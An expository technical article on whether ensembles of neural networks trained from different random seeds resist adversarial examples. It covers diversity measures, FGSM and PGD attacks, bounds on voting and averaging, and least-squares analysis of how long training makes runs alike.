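# Ensembles Trained from Different Random Seeds: Training Length, Diversity and Adversarial Robustness

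## Seed ensembles and adversarial attacks: the background

A seed ensemble is a group of neural networks with the same architecture and training data, whose training runs differ only in their random choices. The group gives a single answer by averaging its members' outputs or counting their votes. Engineers mostly use seed ensembles to improve accuracy and to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. They are also a candidate defence against adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The hope is that an alteration tailored to one network will leave most of the others unaffected. According to one claim, this depends on how long the networks train, because long runs make them more similar and stopping early keeps them different.

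### What the seed decides

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one probability for each class. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the program draws a small batch of labelled examples, computes the loss L (a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

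θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

The symbol θ stands for all the weights, x for the inputs, y for their correct labels and η for the step size. An epoch is one pass through the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard test bed, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels and divided into ten classes. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs in batches of 512, or roughly 49,000 steps per run.

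The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It fixes the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the random crops and flips that most programs apply to the images (data augmentation). In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) gave each of these three its own seed and found that repeated runs produced the same network when all three were fixed. Getting identical runs also takes some care with the hardware, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounding. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that weights on a graphics processor drifted apart within 100 steps even with everything else held constant, while runs on an ordinary processor agreed in every prediction.

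If a model's loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, training leads to the same place from every start. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) notes that one would then expect identical models trained on identical data to converge on the same parameters. But the loss of a deep network has many low regions, and tiny details of the start decide which of them a run reaches. Summers and Dinneen trained a network twice with the same random choices, changing only a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three epochs the two runs had reached 41.27% and 30.85% accuracy. Both ended at about 90%, but as different networks. Over many repetitions, this one-bit change produced nearly as much variation as all the usual sources of randomness combined.

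The effects of these sources are therefore not additive. In the same experiments, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% to 10.7% of the test images when only the initial weights, only the data order or only the augmentation varied, and on 10.7% when everything varied at once. Jordan found the same for runs of 32 epochs or more, but in runs under 16 epochs each source contributed only part of the spread. Image generators may behave differently. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured how much a standard image-quality score varies between seeds, and found that varying the initial weights alone reproduced 67% of the full spread and varying the data order alone reproduced 51%.

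It is less settled when in training the runs diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network during training, nudged the weights of one copy, and then trained both copies with identical randomness. At the very start, nudging a single weight was enough to send the copies to separate low-loss regions, but the same nudges had far less effect after 0.5% of training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports an early sensitive phase, in which a tiny perturbation leads to separate solutions that disagree in their predictions. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, varied the randomness only after that, and still got almost the full spread in final accuracy. The tests differ in that a single nudge is a weaker disturbance than different randomness at every later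 step, and a spread in accuracy is not the same as a separation in weight space.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, because reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the output. Kwok and colleagues therefore matched up the neurons of their diverged copies before comparing them. They found that matching did not bring the copies any closer to a shared low-loss region, and concluded that the differences are probably functional, though they could not rule out that a better matching method exists.

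The random seed hardly changes a network's accuracy. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each. They averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and that spread was mostly due to which images happened to be in the test set. But the networks differed a great deal on individual images. For example, 36.2% of them classified one test image correctly and the rest did not. Ensembles combine networks like these, which are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

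### Combining the answers

There are two common ways to combine M members. Averaging takes the mean of their predicted probabilities,

p(y | x) = (1/M) · Σ pₘ(y | x),

and picks the class with the highest mean. Voting counts only each member's top class and picks the class with the most votes. The two can differ. Suppose three networks give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, with "dog" as the only alternative. The vote goes to "cat" by two to one. The average for "cat" is 0.38, so averaging picks "dog". An attacker who makes one member extremely confident in a wrong class can therefore swing an average, whereas a vote falls only when enough members change their top class.

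Engineers were already using ensembles of neural networks to raise accuracy, for instance in prediction contests, when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) at DeepMind proposed using them to measure uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, they trained several networks independently, five by default, and averaged their probabilities. Random initial weights and random shuffling of the data made the networks differ enough. They also tried an older way of making ensemble members differ, giving each one a different random sample of the data, but it made performance worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.

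*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still describes these "deep ensembles" as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates, though their advantage narrows once the individual members' probabilities are well calibrated. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses nearly the original method. It trains one architecture from different random initial weights, averages the members' probabilities, and uses the spread between members to measure uncertainty. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) attributes the uncertainty such an ensemble captures to disagreement induced by random initialisation. If the members were identical, the spread between them would be zero even when their predictions were wrong.

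### Adversarial examples

An attacker who wants a misclassification can use the machinery of training in reverse. Training holds the input fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

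x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The sign function discards the size of each entry, so the attack moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. This budget limits the max norm, or ℓ∞ norm, of the change. Other budgets limit a different norm, such as the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a budget is only meaningful when its norm is specified.

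Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success by the large number of input values. A linear model multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε·m·n. Random changes of the same size would largely cancel and, with weights of similar magnitude, typically move the total by only about ε·m·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), that is about 55 times less. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with brightness values from 0 to 1, an attack with an ε of 0.25 raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%.

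It is doubtful that deep networks are close enough to linear for this explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that networks are more non-linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The attack works whether or not the explanation is right, but a single straight step may miss stronger adversarial examples nearby.

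Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and repeatedly found different perturbations with very similar loss. From this they argued that PGD is close to the strongest possible attack that uses only gradients.

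Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. This is an upper estimate, because a better attack might lower it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made afresh at each step. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

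### White-box and transfer attacks

All of those attacks used the gradients of the target network, which makes them white-box attacks. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target's weights trains a substitute network, called the surrogate, builds adversarial examples on it and tries them on the target. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often, even between networks with different architectures, which is the main reason to doubt that a few extra seeds will help.

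The experiments of Mądry and colleagues include the case that matters most for a seed ensemble, a surrogate that is an independently initialised and trained copy of the target:

| Source of the gradients | Attack | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 87.3% |
| The target itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| A second copy, also adversarially trained | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on unaltered images | PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% |

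The white-box attack lowered the target's accuracy by 37.3 percentage points and the attack from the second copy lowered it by 23.1, so about three fifths of the effect transferred from one initialisation to the other. The surrogate trained on unaltered images was almost useless for attacking the target, so how the surrogate is trained evidently matters a lot, at least for this target. Grefenstette and colleagues warn more generally that accuracy under a transfer attack can depend heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are, and may be a poor measure of the target's robustness.

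An ensemble is most likely to withstand a transfer attack when the attacker uses a single surrogate. The attacker finds a perturbation that defeats the surrogate, but the attack succeeds only if the perturbation also defeats enough of the ensemble's members, none of which the attacker has seen. This becomes less likely the more the members' weaknesses differ. Attackers can improve their chances by using several surrogates and keeping only the perturbations that defeat all of them.

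The case for an ensemble is much weaker against a white-box attack. An averaged ensemble is a single differentiable function, so the attacker can run PGD on it to search directly for a perturbation that works on all members together. Voting makes this slightly harder because a vote count has no useful gradient, but the attacker can increase the mean of the members' individual losses instead. Grefenstette and colleagues tried several such workarounds against a four-member ensemble, and using the mean loss worked best. Differences between members can still help if no perturbation within the budget defeats enough of them at once, or if such perturbations are so rare that the search misses them. Only the first case is real protection, because a search that misses them may succeed with more steps or a better loss function.

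### The claim in four links

Researchers soon went from using ensembles for uncertainty estimates to using them for defence, although Goodfellow and colleagues had already written in 2014 that averaging models does not significantly reduce their vulnerability. In 2018 Grefenstette and colleagues studied ensembles as a way to gain robustness through extra computation. They relied on different initialisation alone to keep the members diverse, citing the work on deep ensembles as evidence that this is enough. Strong white-box attacks defeated their plain ensembles, and the robustness they did obtain came from adversarially training the whole ensemble as one model. Relying on seeds for diversity is still attractive because it needs no new architecture or loss function and the members can train in parallel, although five members require five times the computation of one.

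The claim about training length starts from this idea and adds a condition. It runs as a chain:

1. Long training makes members from different seeds alike.
2. Members that are alike share adversarial weaknesses.
3. Shared weaknesses let one perturbation defeat the whole ensemble.
4. Early stopping, which means keeping the networks from an earlier point of training, prevents this at some price in clean accuracy.

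Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail while the others hold. Networks can be alike in their weights, in their predictions on ordinary inputs, or in how they respond to an attack. Even networks with similar accuracy can make different predictions. In Jordan's runs, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds fell from 0.56 to 0.15 percentage points as training went from 4 epochs to 64, yet the fully trained networks still disagreed on individual images.

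Agreement on ordinary inputs also does not determine what happens under attack. Two networks can give the same label to every test image and still have quite different gradients around those images. Networks that often disagree may still share a weakness because they have the same architecture and learned from the same data. To find out whether similar members share weaknesses, researchers have to build attacks on one member and test them on another at several points in training. They also have to attack the ensemble itself, preferably using its own gradients, to see whether shared weaknesses lead to its defeat.

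The case for early stopping is the easiest to misread. If an ensemble of networks stopped early is more robust to attack than an ensemble of fully trained ones, its members may differ more, as the claim requires, or each may be more robust on its own at that stage of training. To distinguish these explanations, a study needs to measure the robust accuracy of single members at both stopping points, as well as that of the ensembles they form.

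## How differences between members weaken an attack

Members of a seed ensemble can differ in many ways, and only some of those differences make an attack harder. There are also many ways to measure diversity, and Kuncheva and Whitaker studied ten of them in 2003, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. The choice of measure matters here because several common ones change with accuracy, and accuracy changes with training length.

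### What the measures capture and miss

Disagreement is the share of inputs on which two members predict different classes. For larger ensembles, researchers usually average it over all pairs of members, as in *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data. It is easy to compute and needs no labels, but the members' accuracy limits how large it can get. Two members that are both right must agree, so two members with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of inputs.

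*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) divides the disagreement between members by their error rate. If two members have 60% accuracy early in training and disagree on 30% of inputs, their normalised disagreement is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If they later reach 95% accuracy and disagree on 4%, it is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. Relative to their errors, the members now differ slightly more than before, even though raw disagreement has fallen by a factor of more than seven. A plot of raw disagreement alone would wrongly suggest that they had become more alike.

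Normalising doesn't remove the effect of accuracy completely. Fort and colleagues also worked out how often two networks would disagree if their predictions were unrelated, apart from both being right much of the time. With accuracies a₁ and a₂ and C classes, the expected disagreement is

d = a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) · (C − 2)/(C − 1)

The last term covers inputs where both members are wrong but choose different wrong classes. With ten classes, the full formula gives 62.2% for the early pair and 9.7% for the late pair. Actual disagreement was 48% of the formula's value for the early pair and 41% for the late pair, so by this measure the members became somewhat more alike. A small change in normalised disagreement is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

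Disagreement also ignores confidence. Suppose there are only two classes, and one pair of members gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 while another pair gives 0.51 and 0.49. The first pair agrees and the second doesn't, although the second pair's outputs are almost identical. The variance of the outputs ranks the pairs the other way round, at 0.0225 against 0.0001. A related measure uses entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability evenly over the classes:

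D = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ H(pₘ)

Here p̄ is the mean prediction of the M members and H is entropy. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that D equals the members' average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mean prediction, a standard distance between probability distributions. D is 0.063 for the first pair and 0.0002 for the second. Both measures share a weakness because they respond to confidence as well as to what the networks have learned. They can change when training only makes every member more certain, even if every predicted class stays the same.

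For regression with squared error, an ensemble's error exactly equals the average error of its members minus the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. *LoMETab* concludes that increasing this distance lowers the ensemble's error only if the increase outweighs any rise in the members' average error. Early stopping involves a similar trade-off, since it may produce members that are more diverse but individually worse.

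The cosine between two members' weight vectors is informative about how similarly they behave mainly when it is high. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared four independently trained networks with BatchEnsemble, a cheaper method whose members share most of their weights. On MNIST, BatchEnsemble members had a weight cosine of about 1 and almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar inputs. The independent networks had a low cosine and disagreed substantially. But a low cosine doesn't guarantee different behaviour. Fort and colleagues sampled networks around a single training run and found that they could lie far apart in weight space while making similar predictions.

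None of these measures involves an attack. Gradient similarity comes closer, because it compares the directions in which an attacker would push the input:

cos(∇ₓL₁, ∇ₓL₂) = (∇ₓL₁ · ∇ₓL₂) / (‖∇ₓL₁‖ ‖∇ₓL₂‖)

When the cosine similarity between two members' input gradients is 1, the same small change to the input is the most damaging one for both. At 0, a small step along one member's gradient leaves the other's loss roughly unchanged, and at negative values it lowers the other's loss. Cosine similarity does not reflect the gradients' lengths or how the gradients change away from the original input.

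The most direct measure is the transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples built on one member that also fool another. *TRS* (2021), a paper on making ensemble members less vulnerable to attacks built on one another, counts a transfer only if both members classify the original input correctly and both misclassify the altered one. Dividing this count by all inputs makes the rate depend on accuracy too. Two members with 60% accuracy and independent errors are both right on 36% of inputs, so their transfer rate can't exceed 36%. At 95% accuracy, the limit is about 90%. Longer training could therefore raise the measured rate just by increasing the number of inputs that both members classify correctly. Dividing by only those inputs removes this effect. Even then, a high rate may mean only that almost any perturbation would fool the target member.

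### When a vote helps

Suppose five members vote and an attack fools each of them with probability p. The attack needs at least three of the five. If the members fail independently, it succeeds with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.3, the three terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the vote fails about 16% of the time. If the members always fail on the same inputs, the vote fails as often as a single member.

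| Chance of fooling each member | Vote fails, independent members | Vote fails, members that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% |

Independence helps only when the attack fools each member less than half the time. If it fools each member 70% of the time, it fools a majority of five independent members about 84% of the time, so the ensemble does worse than a single member. The 84% is slightly too high when there are many classes, because two correct votes would beat three wrong votes for three different classes. Diversity therefore cannot make up for very weak members, but it can help a lot against a transfer attack that rarely works.

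Even if members fail independently on any given image, their failures across the whole set of images can be correlated, because some images are easier to attack than others. Suppose the attack fools each member with probability 0.6 on half of the images and never on the other half. Each member then fails on 30% of all images. A majority vote of five members fails on 68% of the vulnerable images, or 34% of all images, which is worse than a single member. Adding more members pushes the ensemble's failure rate towards 50%.

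Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved general limits of this kind. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one, typically within one to three percentage points of accuracy. Networks from different seeds are one everyday source of such near-equal models. For an odd number k of independent members, each of which the attack fools with probability at most p < ½, the theorem gives

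P(vote fails) ≤ (2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

For p = 0.3, the bound is 65% with five members and 11% with 25. It is loose, since the true value for five members is 16%, but it falls exponentially as the ensemble grows.

A companion theorem allows the failures of any two members to have a correlation of up to ρ:

P(vote fails) ≤ p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / { p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] + k(½ − p)² }

When failures are correlated, adding members eventually stops helping. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.01, the bound approaches 5% as k grows. With ρ = 0.1 it approaches 34%, which is more than the 30% failure rate of a single member, so it guarantees no benefit. The strong guarantee therefore depends on near-independence, which five networks with the same architecture and training data are unlikely to have. Voting may still help at a correlation of 0.1, since the true failure rate may be far below the bound.

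In both theorems, the failure rates are those under the attack actually used. An attack on a single surrogate may leave p small, but one that optimises against all five members at once will tend to raise both p and the correlation. If p exceeds one half, neither theorem applies.

### When an average helps

An averaged ensemble can fail even if no more than half of its members fail, so it needs a separate calculation. A small change δ to the input changes a member's loss by approximately δ · g, where g is the member's loss gradient. If the Euclidean length of δ can be at most ε, an attacker raises the loss most by moving the input a distance ε along g. If g has length 1, the loss rises by about ε.

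Now take K members whose gradients all have length 1 and whose pairwise cosines all equal c. An attacker who wants to raise their mean loss steps along the mean gradient ḡ. Its squared length contains K products of a gradient with itself, each equal to 1, and K(K − 1) products of two different gradients, each equal to c:

‖ḡ‖² = [K + K(K − 1)c] / K² = [1 + (K − 1)c] / K

The mean loss therefore rises by ε · √([1 + (K − 1)c]/K). By symmetry, each member's own loss rises by the same amount. With five members, the square root is 0.45 for c = 0, 0.66 for c = 0.3 and 0.96 for c = 0.9. The attacker therefore needs a budget 2.2, 1.5 or 1.04 times as large to do the same damage as against a single network. Adding members has limited value unless the gradients are unrelated, because the square root can't fall below √c. For c = 0.3, this limit is 0.55, not far below the 0.66 that five members already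 achieve.

The same calculation works for transfer attacks. Assume the attacker trains surrogates from other seeds, and their gradients also have a cosine of c with each other and with every member's gradient. A step along one surrogate's gradient then raises each member's loss by c · ε. A step along the mean gradient of five surrogates raises it by c · ε divided by the square root above. The table gives the rise in the five-member ensemble's mean loss as a fraction of ε.

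| Gradient cosine c | White-box attack on the ensemble | Transfer from one surrogate | Transfer from five surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

If the members' gradients were unrelated, the transfer attack would have no effect, while the white-box attack would keep half of its effect. At a cosine of 0.9, it hardly matters which networks the attacker has or whether the target is an ensemble. The increase from 0.3 to 0.45 in the middle row shows why attackers gain from using several surrogates.

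This first-order analysis leaves out several factors. Real gradients differ in length, and longer ones have more influence on the mean. If the attacker targets the loss of the averaged probabilities instead of the mean loss, each member's gradient is weighted by the probability that member assigns to the correct class, so the attack concentrates on members it has not yet fooled. Under a max-norm budget, the rise in loss depends on the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the square-root formula is only a rough guide. A smaller rise in loss may still be enough to change the predicted class. For example, if a single network fails at a tenth of the permitted budget, an ensemble that needs a perturbation 2.2 times as large still fails within the budget.

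Linear models have no curvature, so for them the first-order calculation is exact. Hsu and colleagues considered an attack with Euclidean budget η on the best linear model, whose weights are ŵ, and asked what the same perturbation does to another model with weights w. For labels y of −1 or 1, a model's margin is y · w·x, which is positive when the prediction is right. Their theorem is that the attack lowers the second model's margin on every input by

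η · ‖w‖ · cos(w, ŵ)

With weights of length 1 and η = 1, the attack lowers the margin by 0.9 at a cosine of 0.9 and by 0.3 at a cosine of 0.3. This multiplies the exponential loss, e^(−margin), by 2.46 and 1.35 respectively. At a cosine of 0, the attack has no effect. If the budget is large enough, a model at a wider angle to the target always ends up with a lower loss than one at a narrower angle, whatever their losses were before the attack.

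In a linear model, the gradient with respect to the input lies along the weight vector, so models with similar weights have similar gradients, and attacks transfer between models with similar gradients. Neither inference is reliable for deep networks, because different weights can compute the same function, and the gradient at one input may be a poor guide to the gradient a short distance away.

*TRS* shows that gradient similarity can be very misleading in a deep network. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose members were trained for low gradient similarity alone kept 56.1% accuracy under a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.02. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD with half that budget. When training also made the gradients change more slowly as the input changed, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 50.5%. PGD could follow the gradients as they turned, so it could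 succeed even if they were at right angles at the starting point. The members' class boundaries may lie very close together even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. For example, two functions can climb the same slope in small steps, with one flat wherever the other rises.

### A bound with curvature and accuracy

*TRS* contains a theorem that brings these factors together. It concerns a targeted attack, one that aims for a particular wrong label, on two networks F and G. A transfer occurs if both networks classify the original input correctly and both give the attacker's label to the altered one. The theorem limits how often this can happen:

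P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ]

It applies only if the denominator is positive. The values in the last column are for illustration and don't come from any real network.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ξ_F, ξ_G | each network's average loss on unaltered inputs | 0.1 each |
| ℓ_min | the smallest loss that either network has on any input for the attacker's label | 4 |
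| ε | the budget, in Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| B | an upper limit on the length of the loss gradients | 2 |
| S | the largest cosine between the two networks' loss gradients, over all inputs and labels | 0 |
| β | an upper limit on how fast the gradients change with distance (a small β means a smooth network) | 1 |

The square root is the one from the averaging calculation with K = 2. If two gradients have a cosine of S, no single direction can line up closely with both, so the perturbation achieves at most √((1 + S)/2) of its full effect on at least one of the networks. The 1 in front of the square root accounts for a targeted attack's ability to also lower the loss for the attacker's label, by up to εB. The term βε² accounts for curvature. The attack can succeed on both networks only if at least one of them already had a fairly high loss on the original input, and the average losses in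 the numerator limit how often that happens.

With the example values, the denominator is 4 − 1.71 − 0.25 = 2.04 and the bound is 0.2 / 2.04, or 9.8%. Raising the gradient similarity S from 0 to 0.9 increases the bound only to 11.3%. Doubling each network's average loss to 0.2 increases it to 19.6%, and making the networks less smooth, with β = 5 instead of 1, increases it to 19.2%. Gradient similarity matters more when the denominator is already close to zero, but there the bound soon exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

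A fall in gradient similarity is not enough by itself to show that early stopping has made an ensemble safer. Suppose that stopping early lowered S from 0.9 to 0 but left each member with an average loss of 0.15 instead of 0.1. The bound would rise from 11.3% to 14.7%, even though the members' gradients had become unrelated. The actual transfer rate need not follow the bound, and stopping early would probably also change B, β and ℓ_min.

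Smoothness alone doesn't protect an ensemble either. *TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer. This bound rises with the smallest gradient cosine between the networks and is stronger when the networks are smooth, so smooth networks with similar gradients are the most certain to share adversarial examples. Only the combination of smoothness and dissimilar gradients guarantees low transfer.

The upper bound is hard to use for predictions about real networks. It takes ℓ_min over all possible inputs, including ordinary pictures of the attacker's class, and a good network has almost no loss for that label on such pictures. One of them is enough to make the denominator negative. S is also a worst case over all inputs and labels, whereas experiments usually report an average over test images. The theorem is more useful as a list of what to measure, which includes the members' losses, the lengths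 of their gradients, their smoothness and the similarity of their gradients.

### From disagreement to shared weakness

Hsu and colleagues also proved a simpler result that doesn't require gradients. When an attacker alters a set of inputs to fool one model, that model's error rate on them can differ from another model's by at most the share of those inputs on which the two models disagree. If an attack reduces one member's accuracy to 10% and a second member disagrees with it on 25% of the attacked images, the second member's accuracy is at most 35%.

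Members that always agree under attack must share the weakness, but disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is right, since they may be wrong in different ways. The result concerns disagreement on attacked inputs, which can't be measured on clean test images.

Hsu and colleagues tested how well ordinary disagreement works as a substitute, using small decision trees because an algorithm can list the near-equal models. They used six tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit risk and reoffending, and obtained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees for each. They attacked the best tree and tested all the others on the resulting adversarial examples. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to be more accurate under the attack. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. On the other two, some trees that made exactly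 the same ordinary predictions as the best tree still withstood the attack well.

This is fair evidence that disagreement on clean data is related to transfer, at least for trees and for attacks on a single model, but it is weaker evidence for a seed ensemble. The researchers could choose from an enormous range of trees, including ones very different from the best, while a seed ensemble is limited to the networks its few training runs produce. They also considered a different defence, in which the operator replaces a model after an attack instead of combining several models' answers. They report that this defence can still work for trees when the attacker targets several at once, and they argue that such attacks are difficult, partly because of the computation involved. Computation is much less of an obstacle with neural networks, because the attacker can find the gradient of the mean loss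 with one gradient calculation per member.

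## Why long training could make differently seeded networks alike

Long training provably makes runs from different seeds alike when the model is linear in its weights and trains on squared error. An exact formula gives the gap between two such runs, and most of the gap disappears with long training. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, so researchers have looked for other reasons why the seed's influence might fade. Their arguments rest on quite different assumptions, and some imply that networks are most alike early in training.

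### The least-squares case

Let X be a matrix with one training input per row, y the vector of target values and w the weights of a linear model. The loss is

L(w) = ½ ‖Xw − y‖²

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights move continuously in time t:

dw/dt = −X′(Xw − y)

Here X′ is the transpose of X. Now take two runs on the same data that start from different weights, and let Δ be the difference between their weight vectors. Subtracting one run's equation from the other's cancels the targets:

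dΔ/dt = −X′X · Δ, and therefore Δ(t) = exp(−t · X′X) · Δ(0)

The eigenvectors of X′X are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs. Each has an eigenvalue s, which is large if the training inputs vary a lot in that direction and zero if they have no component in it. Training for time t multiplies the gap between the runs along each eigenvector by e^(−st). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, obtained the same factor for a single run that starts with all its weights at zero.

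Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. This changes X′X to X′X + λI in the equation for Δ, so the gap shrinks by an extra factor of e^(−λt) in every direction. The table shows the share of the initial gap that remains.

| Eigenvalue s | t = 100, no decay | t = 1,000, no decay | t = 100, λ = 0.001 | t = 1,000, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
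| 0.01 | 36.8% | 0.005% | 33.3% | 0.002% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Training length matters most in the middle row, because the gap vanishes long before t = 100 where the data vary a lot, and only weight decay can close it where they don't vary at all. The formula covers only the differences in initial weights between seeds. Different data orders also add noise, which dies out if the step size shrinks towards zero or if the model can fit every example exactly.

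Ali and colleagues also compared early stopping with ridge regression, which is least squares with weight decay, trained to the end. Stopping at time t gave a similar model to a ridge penalty of 1/t, with at most 1.69 times the expected error. For a single model that starts from zero, early stopping and weight decay are therefore close substitutes. But they have opposite effects on the diversity of a seed ensemble, because fully trained ridge runs all reach the same single minimum wherever they started, while runs stopped early still differ.

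### Directions that the data never touch

If ordinary inputs have no component in a direction, the weights in that direction don't affect the model's outputs on those inputs. Two ensemble members can then agree on every ordinary input and still have different weights in that direction. But an attacker may move an input in any direction. A change of δ alters the output of a linear model by w · δ, which includes the contribution of any initial weights that training left in place.

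Suppose all members have learned the same weights u, of length 1, and each also has its own leftover weights r. The leftovers are perpendicular to u and to each other, as independent random vectors in many dimensions nearly are. They start with length 1, and weight decay with λ = 0.001 shrinks them to 0.905 by t = 100 and to 0.368 by t = 1,000. Since a linear model's input gradient is its weight vector, the strength of each attack follows directly:

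| Quantity | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two members' gradients | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| White-box attack on one member | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| White-box attack on the average of five members | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Transfer attack on that average from a sixth network | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The last three rows give the change in output per unit of Euclidean budget. Longer training makes the members more alike and strengthens the transfer attack, as expected from the claim about training length. But it weakens both white-box attacks, because the leftover weights that made the members different also made each member easier to attack. In this example, stopping early makes the ensemble more robust to an attacker who has only a surrogate, but slightly less robust to one who has full access.

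Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that a simple non-linear network has the same weakness. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Only the hidden layer's weights train, and all training inputs lie in a flat subspace. Every update to a neuron is then a weighted sum of training inputs, so its weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their initial values however long training lasts. With high probability, the part of the network's input gradient that points out of the subspace has a length of at least

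√( ½ · (k/m) · (ℓ/d) )

In this formula, k of the m neurons are active on the input, and ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace. If k/m and ℓ/d are both one half, the length is at least 0.35. Starting from smaller weights or adding weight decay made the network more robust in these directions, as in the linear model.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small perturbation out of the subspace can flip the predicted class, but the theorem applies only when there are far more dimensions outside the subspace than neurons. For images with 3,072 values, it covers a hidden layer of at most eight neurons. Real images also lie only roughly in such a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the data still vary a little in many of the others. These low-variance directions resemble the case in the middle row of the first table, where training removes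 the seed's influence slowly.

The perturbation in the proof is a combination of the network's initial weights, so networks trained from two different seeds should have nearly unrelated perturbations. But attacks do transfer between seeds, as in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, so the mechanism in the proof can't be the only source of adversarial examples in practice.

### Very wide networks

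Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended the linear analysis to deep networks with very wide hidden layers. In such a network, each weight barely moves during training, but the many small movements together change the output a great deal. The network stays close to a model that is linear in its weights, though not in its inputs. For squared error and infinite width, the gap between two seeds' outputs on the training inputs is

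g_train(t) = exp(−ηΘt) · g_train(0)

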